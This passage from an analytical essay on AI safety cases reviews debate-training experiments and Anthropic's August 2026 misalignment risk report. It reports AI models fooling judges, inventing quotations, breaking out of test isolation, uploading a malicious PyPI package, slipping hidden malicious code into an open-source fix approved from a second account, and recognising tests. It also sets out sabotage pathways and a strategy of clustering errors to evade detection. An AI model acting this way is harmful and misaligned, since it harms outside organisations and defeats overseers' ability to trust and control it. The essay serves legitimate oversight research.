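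But the critic could fool the judge too. Without a word limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first copy reply made up for some of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy improved but the critic learned to make spurious criticisms.

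They instructed the first copy to give wrong answers as well. Training overrode the instruction, and the model's accuracy recovered. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model told to give wrong answers has no reason to wait until after training to give them.

### Whether judges are good enough

The theorems rely on correct human judgements at the end of each debate. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but training will teach the debaters to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

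Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the risks of mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements. The experiments involved 507 people.

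| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did. But their score of 57.6% was low, given that guessing would yield 50%, and the theorems assume a far more reliable judge. Results for AI judges were mixed, though the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

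People also have biases that a debater can exploit. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's argument appealed to such a bias, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 written responses (62%). Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge by testing five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference on the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its criticism instead of just accepting it. Five pairs are too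 few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions in advance.

In the same study, further rounds of argument after a single critique had no measurable benefit. In the theorems, a weak judge can handle a long calculation because each round narrows the dispute. Experiments in which nearly all the benefit comes from one critique are evidence that criticism helps, but they hardly test whether repeated rounds can narrow a dispute in this way.

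### When the model chooses which cases fail

Even if training succeeds, the judges are good enough, and the error rate is only ε, the model may be able to choose which of its answers are wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and ask how many errors the model would need to do serious damage.

If the agent takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run and ε is 0.1%, it makes one error per run on average. The chance of successful sabotage depends on how many errors sabotage requires and whether the agent's errors occur at random.

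| Wrong actions needed in one run | Chance per run if errors are random | Highest chance if the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | less than one in 10^18 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |

To reach the 5% in the top row, the model makes no errors in 19 runs out of 20 and 20 errors in the other, so it still averages one error per run. Buhl and colleagues require the runs to be isolated so that the model cannot spread a plan across several runs. Isolation doesn't prevent this strategy, because each copy can sabotage its own run at random with a probability of one in 20.

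As a further defence in the sketch, a separately trained checker debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company also keeps holding debates about the agent's actions and retraining it on the results, so a form of sabotage that the debates can detect should not last long. These defences are reasonable when the stakes are low, meaning that the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For example, a fake result may waste months of research, but the company can recover from it.

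In high-stakes use, a single wrong action can cause a disaster, as in the bottom row of the table. Keeping the chance of disaster below 1% per run would then require an error rate below one in 100,000, and retraining after a disaster would be too late. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about continued training and tolerable errors both fail in this case, and that it probably includes the most dangerous superhuman systems.

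They suggest debating many candidate actions before carrying any out, which would reduce the risk if the candidates' errors were independent, but not if a model deliberately put the same flaw into every candidate. They also hope that methods for ruling out exploration hacking could find situations where a model would behave badly, so that developers could train it on those situations before using it.

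## Anthropic's misalignment risk report of August 2026

The debate sketch sets out what a company would have to establish about a system it might build one day. Anthropic has to decide now whether to keep using models that its staff already rely on for coding and research, but it has no proof of how they will behave. It instead publishes a written argument every few months about how much risk its models pose. It does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks.

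Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment is close to a safety case. It makes eight claims, supports most of them with subclaims and evidence, and concludes that the risk is "low".

### The models and the eight pathways

The report describes the situation on 15 July 2026 and focuses on two models. Anthropic offers the first, Claude Mythos 5, only to invited organisations. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights but stricter safeguards. The second model, which the report calls Model 2, is somewhat more capable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending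 to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

A model that never leaves the company can still influence its research, including the training of later models. Anthropic therefore considers how a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight pathways. A model might hold back effort across a wide range of safety research, or undermine particular projects. It might plant backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use, or poison those models' training data. It might copy its own weights to outside computers and run there, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also undermine research at other large AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

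The report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this exclusion directs attention to deliberate harm and away from harm that a model does incidentally while pursuing something else.

### Known and unknown misalignment

Anthropic defines a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The computation need not be observable, so the definition covers deceptive alignment, including silent scheming behind a harmless answer. However, nobody has a tool that can reliably check whether a computation meets this definition.

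Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think that it probably exists. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. It is "pervasive" if it appears on a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing ought to reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic adds up the risk from three kinds: known, unknown pervasive, and unknown context-dependent. For each kind,

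risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition, so it is useful only if someone can estimate the terms. Anthropic gives its estimates in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
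| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so harm by routes other than the eight pathways adds little risk. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk, because few people would have both the motive and the ability to hide a capable backdoor. The theorems about undetectable backdoors show that an attacker who controls the weights can hide one, so this claim depends mostly on access and motive. Mowshowitz adds that someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse damage than they intended.

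A deceptively aligned model would probably belong in the bottom row of the table. The narrow condition that sets it off could be, as Mowshowitz suggests, its confidence that nobody is testing it. Anthropic's arguments are weakest for this row, where it relies mainly on experience with earlier models and on the number of things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic makes a more detailed case against pervasive misalignment. It argues that this is unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments in which it tried to produce misaligned models, somewhat unlikely given how it trained these two, and unlikely given the results of its alignment assessment, a large set of tests for misaligned behaviour. It concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Whether that follows depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose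 the odds of misalignment start at one to one, and each argument alone would divide them by three. Four independent arguments would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four would fail in the same circumstances, together they might be little stronger than one, which would leave a probability of about 25%. At least two of them do share the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed the misalignment if it had been there.

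### What a clean record proves

That assumption is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are the abilities a model would need to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If Claim 1 is true, a model with a harmful aim would probably have left signs of it, so Anthropic can treat the lack of such signs as evidence that there is no such aim. Claim 1 isn't a term in the formula, but the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

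Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that a model is severely misaligned. Let d be the chance that, if it were, someone would have noticed misconduct by now. If an aligned model always has a clean record, then

P(misaligned, given a clean record) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table takes p to be 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

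| Chance that someone would have noticed misconduct (d) | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

The clean record is the same in every row. It cuts the probability to about a ninth of what it was if misconduct would be discovered 90% of the time, but hardly changes it if misconduct would be discovered only 10% of the time.

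A longer clean record is stronger evidence of alignment if each month gives Anthropic a new chance to notice misconduct. If that chance were 10% a month and the months were independent, 22 clean months would be about as strong evidence as passing a single check that catches misconduct 90% of the time. But a model that can hide its misconduct this month can probably hide it next month too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has covert capabilities good enough to hide everything, whether or not it is misaligned. A misaligned model would then have at least a 20% chance of keeping a clean record, however long the record ran, and the probability of misalignment could not fall below about 2.2% without evidence about the covert capabilities themselves.

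Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests in which models do badly at the skills concealment would take: reasoning without writing the steps down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. Testers can ask a model to do its best at these tasks, but they can't rely on it to reveal its aims when asked. A model could fail the tests on purpose, but hiding that decision from the testers would already take some of the ability being tested. Slow growth in covert capabilities over several generations of models would therefore be hard to miss. The argument is weaker against a sudden jump, and the report lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

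Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Mowshowitz highlights the report's disclosure that training repeatedly exposed the models' reasoning to grading. If a grader can see the reasoning, a model may learn to write what the grader likes, so reasoning that shows no sign of misalignment is weaker evidence that the model is aligned. In a review included in the report, Claude questions, as Mowshowitz does, whether training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment in particular.

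Another limitation in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Test results for a later model, Mythos 5.2, show that this is a serious concern. Anthropic published the results in November 2026, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines them. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behaviour. The judge found that this awareness had affected a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

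As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount the audit. The discount would be small if the awareness only made the model more talkative. But if it led the model to avoid misconduct, 43% of the audit would provide almost no evidence about the model's behaviour outside tests, and the rest might still omit the situations that matter most.

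The report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started a second one, which deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the document, notes that people found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the second agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because nobody had logged what the agents did. The innocent explanation is plausible, but if an agent had quietly copied something instead, the company might still regard that day as part of a clean record.

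The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Claim 1 will therefore probably be harder to support for later models than it was for these two.

### Claude models on the real internet

By August the record included AI models entering real systems without authorisation. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three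 organisations.

The company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

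Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This makes the record much better evidence than it was in July, at least about break-ins. A search that missed half of all such incidents would have a 6% chance of finding all four again. That calculation assumes the four incidents were independent and typical, but they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about less visible misconduct, such as deliberately poor work on safety research.

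In all four cases, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. The models may have simply believed the instructions, though that is hardest to accept in the incident with Mythos 5, which concerned Anthropic most. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but the environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and Anthropic found the model's actions consistent with knowing this. When researchers altered the transcript to make it more obvious that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

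In UK AISI's test, by contrast, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. They asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI found unsanctioned action in ten of the 122 runs, and nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to a real open-source project along with a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change.

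The remaining run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions that UK AISI counted, so such actions are not unique to either company's models. Isolation also failed in both companies' tests. OpenAI had isolated its test, but the models were capable enough to break out, whereas nobody had properly isolated the tests in which Claude models reached the internet. Better configuration would have prevented the failures with Claude models, but perhaps not the one in OpenAI's test.

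Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models, so they are known misalignment, the subject of Claim 2. That claim is about catastrophic harm, which the incidents did not cause. But Anthropic published the risk report before reviewing the transcripts from UK AISI's test, so it assessed the harm from known misalignment without having studied the most recent example.

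The incidents also provide some support for Claim 1, since the models made no successful effort to hide what they were doing and anyone who read the transcripts could see it. But the fourth incident still went unnoticed for about seven months. Claim 1 is about whether misconduct leaves visible signs, and the value of a clean record also depends on whether anyone sees them. Suppose misconduct leaves a readable trace 95% of the time and someone reads and recognises one in five of those traces. The chance of noticing misconduct is then 19%, and a clean record lowers the illustrative 10% only to 8.3%. Mowshowitz makes the same objection, asking whether a company that overlooked these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure can be sure it would notice something worse.

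Written reasoning also looks less reliable after the PyPI incident. A reader who trusted the model's statements would have concluded that it believed no real system was at risk. If a model can write down a convenient belief and act as though that belief were false, a search of its reasoning for harmful intentions could find none.

Anthropic addresses low detection rates in its argument for Claim 5. A model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably have to make many attempts, and Anthropic would need to catch only one. If it has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of noticing at least one of 20 and a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one of 100. This is a good argument about harm that builds up slowly and that the company can reverse. It offers much less protection against a single irreversible act, and it fails if the model can tell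 which attempts nobody will see. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately. It thinks the most likely routes are a model escaping with its weights or continuing to run inside the company without permission, and argues that it would probably detect and stop either before it did catastrophic damage. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would do little harm.

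The break-ins may be hardest to reconcile with Claim 7. None closely follows any of the eight pathways. The models were attacking outsiders' systems to complete an exercise, not sabotaging research or helping future models, and the report has no chapter on offensive cyber capability. Claim 7 requires only that routes outside the list add little catastrophic risk, not that the list include every harm. Even so, Anthropic changed its conclusion because of events it had not anticipated in its list.

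In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research, another organisation that studies the control of AI systems, identifies a different gap. A model that is well behaved at release could become misaligned in use, and the misalignment could then spread. This becomes more likely as developers give their models lasting memory and access to more of the company's work. According to the essay, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos was the only company report to have discussed this risk explicitly.

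### From "very low" to "low"

Before August 2026, Anthropic had repeatedly called the risk from misalignment in its models "very low". It first did so in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice report on the models Anthropic had deployed in the summer of 2025. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by a model would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

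Anthropic's first regular *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, again rated the risk "very low". Its argument began with what to expect given earlier models and training incentives, then turned to the alignment assessment. The August report instead begins with covert capabilities. This is an improvement because it makes explicit the assumption on which the other evidence depends.

In April, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, and found the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. The summary of the June report on Mythos 5 at first described the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the report (Anthropic, 2026).

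Seven weeks later the company raised the rating to "low" after all, mainly because of the cyber incidents. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that it had chosen the higher one as a precaution because it had become less certain.

Raising a rating without changing the argument may look inconsistent, but it can be reasonable. An argument may have a mistake in it, and the risk that remains in that case can be larger than the risk the argument estimates. Suppose that a sound version of the argument would put the risk at one in 10,000, but that there is a 1% chance the argument is badly wrong and the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then

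0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

This is six times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument contains a mistake. An unexpected incident is a good reason to think a mistake is more likely, even if nobody has yet found the step that failed.

Mowshowitz disputes that the arguments ever supported "very low". Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could answer that "low" in Claim 8 is only an upper limit, but neither side can settle the matter because the report does not strictly define "very low", "low" and "medium". Mowshowitz would lean toward "medium". The change shows that Anthropic became less confident over the summer, but not whether it now puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in a million.

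The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic has asked METR to review its arguments since the pilot report. It supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and did much the same in early 2026 with a separate report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of that report, and a second review covers a revision METR received on 3 March.

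METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the reasoning, and judged several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to reveal misalignment that was present. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be others. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

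These doubts concern d in the formula for a clean record, so they affect the most important step in Anthropic's later argument. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. That inference is reasonable for ordinary use. But an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system during a test in January, and neither Anthropic nor METR knew. This would not have refuted METR's conclusion, which was about catastrophes, but it shows that a report of no major incidents can easily mean only that nobody has found any.

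In the same months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. For other developers, this is the closest equivalent to Anthropic's own reports. It has the advantage that an outside organisation applied the same approach to all four companies, whereas a developer that writes its own report can choose which threats to consider and what it means by "low".

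METR had much less information when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced broader access for outside evaluators.

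Reviewers who see only the written argument can find gaps in its logic, but they must take most of the evidence on trust. They cannot search the transcripts for incidents the company missed, or check how often the models recognised that they were being tested. This matters especially when an argument depends on what the company did not find.

METR had far more access when it examined the report's section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data with METR, which published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic had concluded in August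 that they had not. METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three.
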